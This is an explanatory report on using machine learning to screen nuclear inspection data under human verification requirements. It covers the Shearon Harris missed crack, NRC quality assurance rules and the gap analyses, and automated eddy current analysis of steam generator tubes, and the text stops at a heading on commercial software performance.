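# Machine learning in nuclear safety decisions under a human verification requirement

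## What verifying every output means in a nuclear safety decision

Nuclear power plants produce more inspection data, sensor readings and written reports than their staff can comfortably read. Plant owners, their contractors and regulators have begun to do part of this reading with machine learning, which is software that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. The software marks suspicious ultrasonic echoes, sorts problem reports by importance, monitors instruments for drift and drafts documents. A qualified person must usually verify what it produces. How much protection this gives depends on what that person looks at, which is easiest to see in a case that involved no machine learning.

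Operators control the nuclear reaction in a pressurized water reactor through 60 to 80 metal tubes in its steel lid, called the vessel head. Hot water under pressure can slowly crack these tubes near their welds. During refuelling outages, inspectors run an ultrasonic probe along the inside of each tube, and analysts check the recorded echoes for signs of a crack. According to EPRI Journal's *From Hours to Minutes* (2025), one vessel head yields the equivalent of about four miles of data, and an indication worth a closer look may take up a quarter of an inch of it.

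In spring 2012, analysts from the contractor AREVA read such data for the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina. The inspection revealed flaws in four of the tubes, or nozzles, but the analysts passed nozzle 49. A year later, the plant's owner asked the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a non-profit that does research for the power industry, to read the same recordings again. EPRI's reviewers found a crack 0.26 inches long in nozzle 49, and the plant shut down for repairs on 15 May 2013. New measurements indicated that the crack went about a quarter of the way through the tube wall, and nothing had leaked.

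*Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), a special inspection report by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a crack that two qualified analysts missed after reviewing all of the 2012 data. NRC inspectors interviewed senior examiners from the contractor, the plant owner and EPRI, who all confirmed that the crack was visible in the data and that a qualified examiner should have found it. One analyst had worked 24 days without a day off and the other 17. They sat close together in a noisy room, and their accounts conflicted on whether the two reviews had been independent.

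The plant owner's staff had also checked that all the data sheets were complete and that the electronic recordings showed the probe had covered the whole area. They did not judge any signal, so their check could not have caught the crack, however carefully they did it.

### Who decides, who checks and who answers

At Harris, a contractor's analyst made the judgement and a second analyst checked it, but the NRC recorded the resulting violation against the plant's owner. It rated the violation as of very low safety significance. The owner is the licensee, the company that holds the plant's licence and is responsible for its safety. Under the quality assurance rules in Appendix B to Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the licensee may delegate the work to contractors but "shall retain responsibility" for the quality programme.

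European practice divides the roles in much the same way. The fullest description is in the *European Methodology for Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing* (2026) from ENIQ, a utility-led network that writes guidance on nuclear inspection. The licensee decides which inspections need formal proof, specifies the flaws they must find, and has ultimate responsibility for the procedure even if a contractor wrote it. The contractor, or inspection vendor, carries out the inspection. The regulator sets or reviews the basic requirements and audits the licensee against them.

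The qualification body stands between them. It is a panel of experts that may be an outside organisation, an independent department of the utility or a group convened for a single job. It handles qualification, which is formal proof, through technical argument and tests on known flaws, that an inspection method finds what it must find. If the method passes, the body issues a certificate. Where the law also requires the regulator's approval to use the method, the regulator gives that separately, with the certificate as supporting evidence.

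Qualification has two limits that matter once software is involved. First, it can cover only flaws described in advance, and ENIQ considers it impossible when nobody can specify the type and position of the defects. Second, it cannot guarantee how people will perform in an actual inspection, so ENIQ recommends audits, repeat inspections and freedom from excessive time pressure. Harris is a fairly good example of the second limit, since the NRC's inspectors found both analysts fully qualified.

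All this effort goes into a vessel head because the head is safety-related, a term with a legal meaning in the United States. As eCFR's *§ 50.2 Definitions* (the eCFR is the online edition of the federal regulations) puts it, the class takes in the structures, systems and components that must keep working during and after the accidents a plant's design has to withstand, so as to do any of the following:

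- keep the reactor coolant pressure boundary intact, meaning the vessels, pipes, pumps and valves that hold the pressurized cooling water;
- shut the reactor down and keep it safely shut down;
- prevent or limit accidents that could expose people off the site to radiation.

The vessel head is part of the pressure boundary. The general design criteria, also in the eCFR, require that the boundary have "an extremely low probability" of abnormal leakage or gross rupture and that its design allow periodic inspection. A pump could be expensive and important to the plant but not safety-related if it met none of the conditions in the list. Whether the strictest quality rules apply to a part depends on its legal class. Those rules also apply to software that helps to judge a safety-related part, in ways the next section describes.

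### From an echo to a flag

Suppose now that a trained classifier reads the echoes first. A classifier is software that has learned from examples to sort data into classes such as "flaw" and "no flaw". Its developers start with recordings for which they already know the right answer. The model computes an answer for each recording, and the training program measures the error and adjusts the model's internal numbers, or weights, to reduce it. The program repeats this process many times.

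EPRI reported in a 2022 technical brief that the team developing its vessel head model used recordings from retired vessels, new heads and practice blocks. Because real cracks are scarce, the team added artificially generated "virtual flaws" to get enough examples. The model learned to pick out both arc-shaped echoes from the tips of a crack and breaks in the lateral wave, the sound that travels directly between the two halves of the probe. Before qualification, the developers freeze the model so that it no longer changes in use and the same data always give the same output.

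Such a classifier typically gives each region of the data a score, for example between 0 and 1. A high score means that the region resembles the flawed examples. Unless someone has checked the scores against real outcomes, it doesn't necessarily mean that a crack is likely. The developers then choose a threshold, and the software flags every region that scores above it for a person to review. A lower threshold catches more cracks but also gives the analysts more harmless echoes to look at.

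To illustrate the consequences, this section uses an invented inspection of 10,000 regions, 20 of which contain a real flaw, with a tool that flags 3 per cent of the data.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real flaw | 18 | 2 (misses) | 20 |
| Harmless | 282 (false calls) | 9,698 | 9,980 |
| Total | 300 | 9,700 | 10,000 |

A miss is a real flaw that the tool does not flag, and a false call is a flag on something harmless. The detection rate, the share of real flaws that the tool flags, is 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent. Precision, the share of flags that point to a real flaw, is 18 out of 300, or 6 per cent. Accuracy, the share of all regions that the tool sorts correctly, is 97.2 per cent.

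Accuracy is close to useless as a measure when flaws are rare. In this example, a tool that never flagged anything would be 99.8 per cent accurate while missing every crack. Lowering the real tool's threshold until it catches all 20 flaws would produce 1,000 flags. Precision would drop to 2 per cent and accuracy to 90.2 per cent, yet anyone responsible for a reactor would prefer this setting. ENIQ's *Qualification of Non-Destructive Testing Systems that Make Use of Machine Learning* (2021) therefore points to measures that follow the trade-off between missed flaws and false flags across thresholds. One of them, the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, plots the detection rate against the share of harmless regions that get a flag.

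The number of false calls also depends on who counts them. In a field trial at an American plant, EPRI classed only about 13 per cent of the flags as the model's own false calls, because nothing in the tube explained them. Another 56 per cent came from weld interfaces and mechanical marks, which EPRI thought the model was right to flag because a person has to judge them. Under the definition used here, a flag on such a mark is also a false call if the mark turns out to be harmless. Two suppliers' figures may therefore not be comparable, even if both report honestly.

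People see a tool's false calls, and ENIQ suggests monitoring their rate as an early warning. A tool given data unlike its training examples has far more chances to flag something harmless than to miss something real, so trouble should show up first as a rise in false calls. One of EPRI's tests is consistent with this. On data from a plant whose inspection set-up was rare in the training examples, the model flagged 13 per cent of the volume, against 5 per cent or less in the field trial, and still flagged every flawed region. But the signal is indirect, because a new kind of crack that the model mistook for ordinary metal would produce no extra flags.

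### Four ways to have a human in the loop

The NRC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* for 2023 to 2027 ranks possible uses of AI by how autonomous the AI is. At level 2, "collaboration", algorithms make recommendations that could affect safety, and a person vets them and carries them out. At level 4, the machine decides with no human intervention. The NRC expects that systems at higher levels may need more scrutiny. At least four working arrangements could be described as level 2, or as "a human in the loop", and they differ sharply in which errors the human can see.

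**Full review.** A person examines all the data, flagged or not. Misses and false calls are both in front of the analyst, so this is the only one of the four that offers a chance to catch every error in the table. It offers a chance and no more, as the two analysts at Harris demonstrated without any software to mislead them. Flags may also change how people look. ENIQ wants the model qualified even where an analyst reads the complete dataset, because the model's results influence the analyst. (The tendency to accept a tool's output, or its silence, in place of one's own search is automation bias, and a later section weighs the evidence for it.)

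**Flagged-only review.** The person examines only what the tool has flagged, which is 300 regions in the table's example. The analyst can reject the 282 false calls, but can also wrongly dismiss one of the 18 real flaws, and cannot find the two that the tool missed. The arrangement appeals to plant owners because it reduces the reading. In EPRI's field trial, flags covered about 2 per cent of the data, which cut the reading from 4.4 miles to 463 feet. The AI-assisted analysts reached the same results as the vendor's analysts, who reviewed the data separately in the traditional way.

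The inspector makes the final decision on every flag, as EPRI stresses, but 98 per cent of the data is not flagged. ENIQ treats responsibility for the areas without flags as having passed to the model. The same tool is therefore at level 2 on the NRC's scale where it raises a flag, but looks much more like level 4 where it does not.

A serious argument for working this way is that people also miss cracks when they are tired, whereas fatigue does not affect a frozen model. In the qualification process that EPRI proposed, the examiners first check whether the model has flagged every flawed region in the test. If it has missed even one, the attempt fails before the human candidate sees any data. The examiners therefore do check for flaws the model left unflagged, but only once, beforehand, and on flaws they chose. Whether this is good enough depends on how closely the cracks in the plant resemble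 those in the test.

When a language model drafts a report or part of a licence application, an engineer reads the draft, corrects it and signs it. The engineer can catch a wrong number or an unsupported claim by comparing the sentence with its source, but checking each sentence this way won't reveal what the draft leaves out. If it omits the one maintenance record that contradicts its conclusion, every statement in it can still be correct. The engineer may notice the omission if they already know of the record or go back through the source documents.

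In a **sample audit**, a person examines a random selection of the tool's decisions. If the sample includes only flagged regions, the audit can reveal false calls but not misses. Finding misses requires sampling unflagged regions, and the chance of finding one is low when flaws are rare. In the example, an auditor who reads 5 per cent of the 9,700 unflagged regions has about a one in ten chance of seeing at least one of the two missed cracks. Audits are therefore better for estimating how often a tool goes wrong over many inspections than for clearing a particular nozzle.

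A plant can also change its verification arrangement over time. EPRI Journal reported that analysts at the Ringhals plant in Sweden read all the data themselves when they began using an ultrasonic screening tool in 2025. They came to trust the tool within days, and the utility made full use of its screening from the start of the second outage. This probably changed which errors a person had a chance to see, even though the tool was the same.

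A rule to verify every output clearly covers the flags, rankings and sentences a tool produces. It may not cover what the tool leaves out, and whether it does is the main question in each of the cases that follow. If an unflagged region counts as an output, reviewers would have to read it to verify it, and they would lose most of the time saved by reviewing only flagged regions.

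## How existing nuclear rules apply to trained software

The NRC has no regulation written for AI. A licensee that wants a trained classifier to help judge a safety-related part has to work from rules the agency wrote for people, documents and physical components. The most important are the 18 criteria of Appendix B, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Quality Assurance Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants and Fuel Reprocessing Plants*. They date from 1970 and do not contain the word "software". But they cover every activity that affects a safety-related function, including inspection and testing, so they apply to a tool that helps decide whether a vessel head tube has cracked.

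### Independent checks under Appendix B

Criterion III, on design, requires someone other than the original designer to verify the work, though the checker may belong to the same organisation. They can review the design, repeat the calculation by a different or simpler method, or run tests. If they use tests in place of the other methods, they must test a prototype under the most adverse design conditions.

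Criterion III of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50 lists design reviews, alternate or simplified calculations, and testing as ways to verify a design, but only testing transfers easily to a trained model. A reviewer can read the program code, but the behaviour comes from the weights, and there is rarely a simpler calculation that would give the same answer. Tests must cover the most adverse design conditions, which for a crack detector would presumably be the faintest cracks in the metal that produces the noisiest signal. Design changes need controls commensurate with those applied to the original design, so a licensee should probably treat retraining as a design change even if the code is unchanged. Appendix B doesn't settle whether design control covers trained models, since its examples are mostly engineering analyses, such as stress and accident analyses. The closest example is setting acceptance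 criteria for inspections, which is similar to choosing a classifier's threshold.

For nondestructive testing, Criterion IX requires qualified people and qualified procedures. Criterion X adds that the inspector must not be the person who did the work, which stops welders from approving their own welds. It does not require a second analyst to reread an ultrasonic recording, and it does not specify whether an analyst who looked only at the flagged regions has inspected the others.

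Measuring and testing devices need calibration at set intervals. It is unclear how this requirement applies to a frozen model, which cannot drift as a pressure gauge does. Rerunning the model on stored recordings would only reproduce its earlier answers. But the data can drift if the plant changes its probe or settings. A useful equivalent of calibration would therefore be to rescan a practice block with the current equipment and check whether the model still flags the known flaws.

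If the licensee buys equipment, Appendix B requires evidence on site, before anyone uses it, that it meets the purchase specification. The licensee must also assess at intervals how well the supplier controls quality. (Criterion XVI, on finding and correcting problems, matters most for the sorting of problem reports and comes up there.)

### Records that would reconstruct a decision

EPRI's reviewers were able to find the Harris crack a year later because the 2012 recordings still existed. If a classifier had screened that data, an investigator trying to explain why the crack was missed would also have needed the model, its threshold, and some account of which regions a person had looked at.

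Criterion XVII requires "sufficient records" to give evidence of activities that affect quality. An inspection record must at least identify the inspector or data recorder, the type of observation, the results, whether they were acceptable, and what the licensee did about any deficiency. The licensee must also keep related data such as the qualifications of people, procedures and equipment. Retention periods are set by the licensee, consistent with other rules. One such rule, *10 CFR 50 App A*, requires records of the design, fabrication, erection and testing of important equipment to be kept for the life of the plant.

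AI-specific advice is much less binding. The fullest from regulators is *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), a joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and the NRC. The three regulators state that it represents neither requirements nor guidance. The table compares its suggestions with Appendix B on the seven things an investigator would want.

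| Item | Required by Appendix B | Suggested in the 2024 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Not named; qualifications of procedures and equipment | Manage configuration and control retraining |
| Training data | Not named | Specify the data and know what limits they put on the model's use |
| Threshold | Not named; procedures must contain acceptance criteria | Choose measurable indicators of performance |
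| Input | Raw data not named; type of observation | Monitor for data unlike the training data |
| Output | Results and their acceptability | Track error rates and unexpected behaviour |
| Checker's name | Yes | Describe which tasks fall to people and which to the AI |
| Checker's reasons | Not named; action taken on deficiencies | Document the basis for considering the AI safe |

A licensee could meet the listed minimum with a record that names the analyst, gives the result for each flag and describes the repair of each real flaw. That record would not show why the analyst dismissed the other flags, or that nobody had looked at the unflagged data. An NRC inspector could still object that the records were not "sufficient", but the licensee would have no list of further requirements to check in advance.

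### The hunt for gaps

In June 2023 the NRC began an assessment of whether its regulations and guidance could accommodate AI. Its contractor, the Southwest Research Institute (SwRI), delivered the report in October 2024. SwRI began with the regulatory guides, in which the NRC describes acceptable ways of meeting its regulations, because these are often more detailed than the regulations themselves. Nuclear Engineering International gives the three questions that SwRI asked of each guide:

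- Can AI be used within the scope of the guide?
- Is the guide flexible enough to allow it?
- Does the guide give adequate help in evaluating it?

SwRI examined more than 500 guides and found potential gaps in 71, which it sorted into eight categories:

- **Implied manual actions:** the guide assumes that a person performs a task.
- **Special computations:** the guide gives too little help in judging a calculation that uses AI.
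- **Preoperational and initial testing:** the recommended tests may leave out AI systems and their particular ways of failing.
- **Habitability under autonomous operation:** advice on keeping a control room fit for people may need to shift towards protecting equipment.
- **Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting:** the guide assumes that people do these routine jobs. This category has the most guides.
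- **Software for safety-related uses:** the existing advice is adequate but may need a supplement for AI.
- **Radiation safety support:** the guide reserves for certified professionals some work that a language model could partly take over.
- **Training and human factors:** it is unclear how operators' training should change, or whether an AI system needs a switch that hands control back to them.

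As an example of an implied manual action, suppose a guide recommends that a technician read a pressure gauge every shift, compare the reading with a limit and write it down. A camera with image-recognition software could do all of this. Idaho National Laboratory (2024) used gauge reading as one of two test cases when it studied how computer vision fits the requirements for digital safety equipment. The guide does not forbid the camera, since whoever wrote it assumed a technician would do the work. But a plant that installs the camera no longer does what the guide describes, so its staff and the NRC's reviewers have to work out whether the technician was there only to read the number or also to notice a leak on the way to the gauge.

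SwRI found the main potential for conflict in regulations that explicitly or implicitly involve human action. It also found that most regulatory requirements specify only that someone or something complete an action, without giving humans a role. American nuclear law therefore does not always guarantee a human check. Appendix B is firmer than most rules because it requires "individuals" to inspect and "qualified personnel" to perform nondestructive testing. Under other requirements, a person is often involved because there was no alternative in 1970.

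The regulations also generally leave the choice of calculation method open, except for emergency core cooling and fracture toughness (a metal's resistance to crack growth), where they call for models based on physics.

SwRI thought that writing new guides on issues common to many uses would be more practical than adding AI to the 71 existing guides. It recommended guidance on data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design and documenting AI-based computations. It also suggested that the NRC study other agencies' work and run a pilot on a technology the industry is likely to use. The advice on fail-safe design, which bears directly on misses, is that a system should actively detect anomalous output and input very different from its training data. This would help with an unusual recording but not with a faint crack in an ordinary one.

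At the workshop where NRC staff presented these findings, industry representatives asked for regulatory "sandboxes", in which companies and the NRC could work through safety-related uses of AI together (Lamb, *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop*).

### Nine options, and what came of them

An NRC working group then discussed nine options for addressing the gaps and sorted them into two groups, according to *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, September 2025).

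| Preferred | Less desirable |
|---|---|
| A technical report in the NRC's NUREG series | Revising existing guides one by one |
| A research information letter | Relying on consensus AI standards |
| Interim staff guidance | Changing nothing |
| A desk guide for staff | Starting a new rulemaking |
| A universal regulatory guide on AI | |

The group based its view on the uses of AI it knew about and on how mature the technology was. Each subject area would choose its own form, since a desk guide might help inspectors but would be little use to someone developing a cybersecurity plan. Work would start with the topics where AI was likely to be used first, such as online monitoring of instruments.

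None of the working group's preferred options would bind a licensee. According to the NRC's 2023 strategic plan, binding requirements are found only in laws, regulations, licences and orders. If the NRC adopts the group's preferred options, a plant will have better advice on what to record and check, but its legal duty will still be the general one in Appendix B. The group also acknowledged that, without guidance, neither an applicant nor a reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

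Little of this had reached licensees by late 2026. In November, NRC's *Super Intelligence* page (the agency has used that term for AI since an executive order of 29 September 2026) listed as accomplishments a steering committee, a public workshop held on 15 September and a strategic plan published in 2025, but no new guidance for licensees. This is roughly what the agency had led people to expect in 2023, when the first version of its *Project Plan for the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* left the dates for new guidance open and warned that the work might run past fiscal year 2027.

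### From advising to acting

The NRC has been clearer about which uses will attract more scrutiny. Its 2023 strategic plan sets out a scale of autonomy with five levels. Level 0 involves no AI. At level 1, "insight", AI helps with tasks such as optimisation or business processes that would not affect the plant's safety, security or control. Level 2 is the "collaboration" already described. At level 3, "operation", AI makes decisions and acts on them under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without supervision.

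The biggest step is from level 2 to level 3, because at level 3 the action goes ahead unless a person steps in, whereas at level 2 nothing happens until a person acts on the recommendation. A level 3 supervisor who is distracted or unsure has in effect approved the action.

Nuclear plants already use systems that act without an operator's approval. A reactor protection system, for example, shuts the reactor down when a measurement passes a fixed limit. The NRC calls this automation because engineers wrote the rule beforehand and anyone can look it up. In what the NRC calls an autonomous system, training on data determines both the action and when the system takes it. Engineers can test such a system, but they cannot look up its rule in the same way.

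The three regulators' 2024 paper sorts AI uses into four regions by degree of autonomy and consequences of failure. Tools that help design or maintain safety systems, such as an ultrasonic classifier for vessel heads, fall in the region where failure could have serious consequences but a person has time to check the output before anyone acts on it. The regulators want a robust verification process for any output in this region, because an unnoticed error could significantly affect safety. They also warn of common-cause failure, in which the same AI system goes wrong at several reactors. A model's blind spot affects every plant that uses the model, unlike a tired analyst's missed cracks at a single plant.

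Failure matters just as much for AI-optimised control and protection algorithms, but a person may not be able to verify their output in time. So either the AI has to work properly or something more robust has to limit the damage when it doesn't.

A tool may also belong in a more serious region than its owner thinks. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses turbine maintenance data and recommends less maintenance. The turbine is not itself a reactor safety system, but it then trips more often, the reactor trips with it, and the protection systems have to operate more than they should. When classifying a tool, the regulators would consider whether it can miss an existing fault and whether people can verify its output by other means. A classifier does badly on both criteria if people review only the items it flags.

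### Three regulators and the EU on human checking

CNSC, ONR and NRC acknowledge the weakness of the human check. Reactor operators learn to trust their instruments because these are reliable and because a second instrument usually exposes a faulty one. Many AI systems come with no explanation of their output and no obvious second reading to compare it with, so some people will second-guess everything the system does, while others will assume it is always right, stop monitoring it, and no longer be an effective backup. The regulators suggest displays of uncertainty, alarms for doubtful performance, training in how to recognise AI failures, and minimum qualifications for people whose jobs AI has changed.

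The regulators also write that nobody can yet quantify how likely an AI component is to fail. The usual engineering argument is that if a tool misses one crack in ten and a person misses one in ten, the two together miss one in a hundred. That calculation requires a failure rate for each, and the failures must be independent. By the regulators' account, the tool's failure rate isn't available, and complacency can lead the person to miss the same cracks as the tool. Their remedy is to rely more on the surrounding system, with simple, well-understood equipment limiting what the AI can do. That works well for a controller, whose output an engineer can confine to a safe range. It's harder to see an equivalent for a missed crack, other than a second look at the data or a later inspection.

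*The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), which Britain's ONR commissioned, reached a conclusion close to SwRI's. It found ONR's safety assessment principles strong, but said the guidance beneath them would need interpretation and additional reasoning before anyone could apply it meaningfully to machine learning. The study mostly assumed models that stop learning before deployment, because a model that keeps learning could become unsafe after it has passed its tests. It also pointed out that even robust testing can miss defects that lie between the test cases. A frozen model that passes thorough testing could therefore still fail on other data.

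Although the regulators agree on some points, they warn that one country's acceptance of a use of machine learning does not bind the others, and each may want to do its own assessment.

The European Union has gone further and put human oversight of AI into law. Article 14 of its AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. The Act does not name nuclear plants, but its list of high-risk uses includes AI intended as a safety component in the supply of electricity, which could plausibly cover a system that helps protect an operating reactor. An ultrasonic screening tool is a more doubtful case, since it informs a person who then decides on a repair, and the Act exempts some tools that only do preparatory work. As passed in 2024, the Act applied these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission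 proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

### The 2026 rewrite of American reactor rules

The NRC is rewriting many of its regulations under Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. Its largest proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, appeared in July 2026 and is more than 550 pages long. It would change quality assurance without repealing Appendix B.

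A new Appendix T would be a voluntary alternative. It would set performance-based criteria, grade requirements by how much each part contributes to safety and risk, and use terms familiar from other industries. It would also remove NRC oversight of suppliers "when appropriate". That could matter for AI because inspection software often comes from a vendor who knows far more about the model than the plant's staff do. The NRC's inspectors at Harris learned much by interviewing the contractor's examiners. With less oversight of suppliers, the agency would depend more on the information the licensee had requested and kept.

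It is unclear how easily an existing plant could switch. In the proposal, the NRC offers Appendix T to applicants who meet certain conditions, but in a press release of 1 July, the NRC (2026) said licensees could opt for it.

The proposal would also change section 50.59, which determines which changes a licensee may make without asking the NRC first. Some changes to safety analysis methods currently need prior review. Licensees could make these changes on their own if they adopted an acceptable programme for verifying and validating their models and quantifying the uncertainty. The NRC expects this to help with "advanced modeling methods". A trained model could therefore enter a safety analysis with the licensee's programme, rather than an NRC reviewer, as the first check. Licensees using this route would have to estimate uncertainty, which Appendix B does not require.

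The proposal would remove some of the record-keeping required after a licence renewal. The NRC's summary of the changes does not mention any new requirement to keep model versions, training data or thresholds.

The comment period closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). *NRC shares more on reactor licensing proposed rule at virtual Q&A* (Marlin, 2026), a post on an industry forum, said the final rule was due in December. The rule was not final in late October, when *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) reported that a different, narrower rule was the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the order. Appendix B applies as it stands until the NRC finishes the rule.

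### Are technology-neutral rules enough?

In an opinion piece for Fierce Network, the analyst Stephen Saunders argues that regulating AI as one more software component is a "category error". Traditional software does what its programmers specified, he says, while AI learns, changes and fails differently, so safety-critical AI needs its own rules. He sees the NRC's recent research on AI as a tacit admission of this.

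Based on SwRI's assessment, the NRC still describes its framework as "generally sufficient" but says that clarification or more guidance may help in targeted areas. Matt Dennis, who presented the working group's options, had been more cautious in February 2025. Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) reports that he considered the regulations flexible enough to adapt, but said that things get "a little more nuanced" when someone has to verify that an AI system is explainable and interpretable.

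Part of the disagreement is about what "sufficient" means. SwRI's review supports the NRC's view that the rules permit AI, since few of them prevent its use. It gives much less support to the view that a reviewer would know what to ask for, because SwRI judged the guidance on AI-based computations generally insufficient. SwRI also reviewed only documents. Giving reviewers a flawed model and seeing whether the existing guides helped them find the flaw would be a much better test of Saunders's claim.

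His argument is weaker for the tools most plants are likely to adopt first. A frozen classifier does not learn or change in use, and the nuclear industry has long used qualification on known flaws, which suits such a classifier fairly well. But it fails differently from conventional software, and the three regulators acknowledge that many existing ways of verifying software may be inadequate to quantify all the errors in AI systems.

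Saunders is also worried about staff. He reports that the Trump administration has proposed cutting the NRC's 2027 budget by about 8 per cent and eliminating nearly 200 positions, while the agency oversees 94 reactors and licenses new designs. This concern is connected to the one about rules, because a detailed rule on AI would specify which records a reviewer should demand, whereas under Appendix B the reviewer has to know enough about machine learning to ask for the threshold.

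## Steam generator tubes and automated eddy current analysis

The nuclear industry has used software to analyze inspection data from steam generator tubes since the early 1980s, before there were rules on AI. At some plants, software has replaced both of the people who would normally read the recordings. Most of these programs follow fixed rules rather than learning from examples, but they raise the same problem as a trained classifier, because a person may never see a flaw that the software fails to flag.

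In a pressurized water reactor, water heated by the core flows through thousands of narrow metal tubes inside a steam generator. Separate water outside the tubes boils, and the steam drives the turbine. The tubes are the thinnest part of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, with walls little more than a millimetre thick. The water inside is radioactive and under higher pressure than the water outside, so a leaking tube lets radioactive water into the steam system, much of which lies outside the containment building. Plants have separate emergency procedures for a burst tube.

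Tubes crack, corrode and wear where they rub against their supports. A plant can plug a damaged tube or line it with a sleeve. The NRC's *Inspection Procedure 50002 Steam Generators* (1996) refers to a repair limit of 40 per cent of the wall thickness, but inspectors could reliably measure the depth of only a few kinds of damage. The procedure treated a tube as defective if it had a crack-like flaw they could not size, so the decision about a crack depends mostly on whether somebody notices it.

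### How a crack becomes a signal

Inspectors pull a bobbin probe, which carries a wire coil, through the full length of each tube. Alternating current in the coil induces small circulating currents, called eddy currents, in the tube wall. A crack diverts these currents, which changes the coil's impedance (its opposition to alternating current). The change is only about one part in a million, according to NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin*, a 2009 report by Argonne National Laboratory. Modern instruments detect this change easily, but it is hard to tell a crack from a dent, a deposit or one of the plates that hold the tubes in place, because these also change the impedance.

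Each disturbance appears as a loop on the analyst's screen. The loop's size, in volts, reflects the strength of the disturbance. Its angle, or phase, helps the analyst estimate a flaw's depth and whether it began on the inside or the outside of the tube. Analysts also compare signals at different frequencies, of which Argonne recorded four, from 20 to 400 kHz. The lowest-frequency signal responds strongly to support plates and weakly to flaws, so it shows where along the tube the probe is. Combining the signals at 400 and 100 kHz suppresses the effect of a support plate and makes a crack beneath it easier to see.

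The bobbin probe is fast but coarse. A rotating probe, which spins small coils around the inside of the tube, gives more detail. Inspectors use it to confirm or dismiss what the bobbin probe picked up and to examine hard-to-inspect places such as the tubesheet, the thick plate that holds the tube ends.

### Two analysts and a third to settle differences

A primary analyst and a secondary analyst independently read the data and list every suspicious signal. A resolution analyst then settles any differences between the two lists. Under the NRC procedure, inspectors check that the plant trains and tests analysts on its own types of damage, tracks each analyst's performance and tells them about their incorrect calls.

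If both analysts miss a flaw, they have no disagreement to resolve. NRC inspectors also re-examine some of the data, but the only tubes the procedure requires them to include are those on which the analysts disagreed, those with a distorted signal, and those with a measured depth close to the repair limit. Someone has already noticed something in each of these tubes. Inspectors may add tubes that both analysts passed as clean, but are not required to.

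### Eleven teams and one set of recordings

To measure how well this process works, Argonne built a mock steam generator for the NRC. It had 400 tubes, each made of nine sections about 30 cm long. Argonne and several other laboratories filled it with hundreds of flaws, most of them real cracks they had grown by exposing tubes to corrosive chemicals. They also added dents, deposits and simulated support plates. Argonne estimated the crack depths from detailed scans because cutting open every crack would have cost too much. It checked the method by cutting up 36 samples.

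Eleven industry teams, each with a primary, a secondary and a resolution analyst, analysed the same recordings while an Argonne proctor watched. Any differences between the teams' results therefore came from how the analysts interpreted the data.

Argonne estimated that the teams detected more than 95 per cent of the most dangerous cracks, those that would leak or burst at three times the normal pressure difference, at support plates and in the open stretches between them. The false call rate was about 2 per cent at support plates and 0.1 per cent in the open stretches. It was 44 per cent at dented support plates because analysts learn to flag dents generously and then check them with the rotating probe. In the tubesheet, the teams found only about 75 per cent of inside-surface cracks that went 60 per cent of the way through the wall, even with the rotating probe.

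The third analyst did not always help. Argonne examined the eleven teams' bobbin results for three cracks that were difficult to read, a total of 33 cases.

| Outcome | Cases |
|---|---:|
| All three analysts flagged the crack | 13 |
| The resolution analyst flagged it, but at least one other analyst had not | 4 |
| The resolution analyst dismissed a correct flag from at least one other analyst | 13 |
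| All three analysts missed it | 3 |

After resolution, the teams had caught the crack in 17 cases. If they had kept every flag from either of the first two analysts, they would have caught it in at least 26, but they would also have made more false calls elsewhere. Argonne chose these cracks as examples of difficult signals, so the ratio does not apply to ordinary ones. Argonne suggested that it might be prudent to limit the resolution analyst's influence over difficult signals.

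A second probe can also lead people to dismiss a real flaw. One crack, about 10 mm long and almost all the way through the wall, gave a signal of 4.5 to 8 volts on the bobbin probe but only about 0.2 volts on the rotating probe. Teams missed it in the rotating data, although Argonne calculated that the tube would have leaked well below the test pressure.

Real steam generators are probably somewhat noisier than the mock-up, which would make flaws harder to find. The study also did not measure the effect of fatigue, a prominent issue at Harris.

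### Software as one reader, then as both

Argonne then tested commercial software and finished its report, *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, in 2012. The NRC published it in 2016. The report lists AREVA, Corestar, Westinghouse and Zetec as suppliers in the American market. Plants had used such programs in place of the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. In the foreword, the NRC wrote that "several" American licensees were using them in 2016.

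If software replaces one of the two analysts, the other still reads all the data. If it replaces both, nobody does unless the plant adds a separate manual analysis.

Argonne describes the conventional programs as rule-based. The one it tested, Zetec's Computer Data Screening, works roughly as follows:

1. It locates the support plates and other landmarks, so that it can apply the right rules to each stretch of tube.
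2. It filters the data to reduce unwanted signals.
3. It picks out peaks that exceed a voltage threshold.
4. It compares each peak's voltage, phase and estimated depth with permitted ranges, and flags the peak only if it meets every condition.

A plant can run several rule sets over the same stretch of tube, and the program flags any signal that passes at least one. A skilled analyst chooses the thresholds and ranges beforehand. Argonne used what it called a training data set for this, but people adjusted the settings and the program did not learn from the data. The test is therefore evidence about fixed rules, not trained classifiers. A clear advantage of fixed rules is that an engineer can usually trace a miss to the condition the signal failed.

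Suppliers now advertise automated analysis for more than bobbin probes. Framatome's brochure *AIDA Integrated Data Analysis Platform* (2025) says the company's system can analyse bobbin, rotating and array probe data fully automatically, in less time and with fewer people. An array probe has many small coils and produces far more data. The performance claims are Framatome's own, not the results of an independent test.

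### How the commercial software performed

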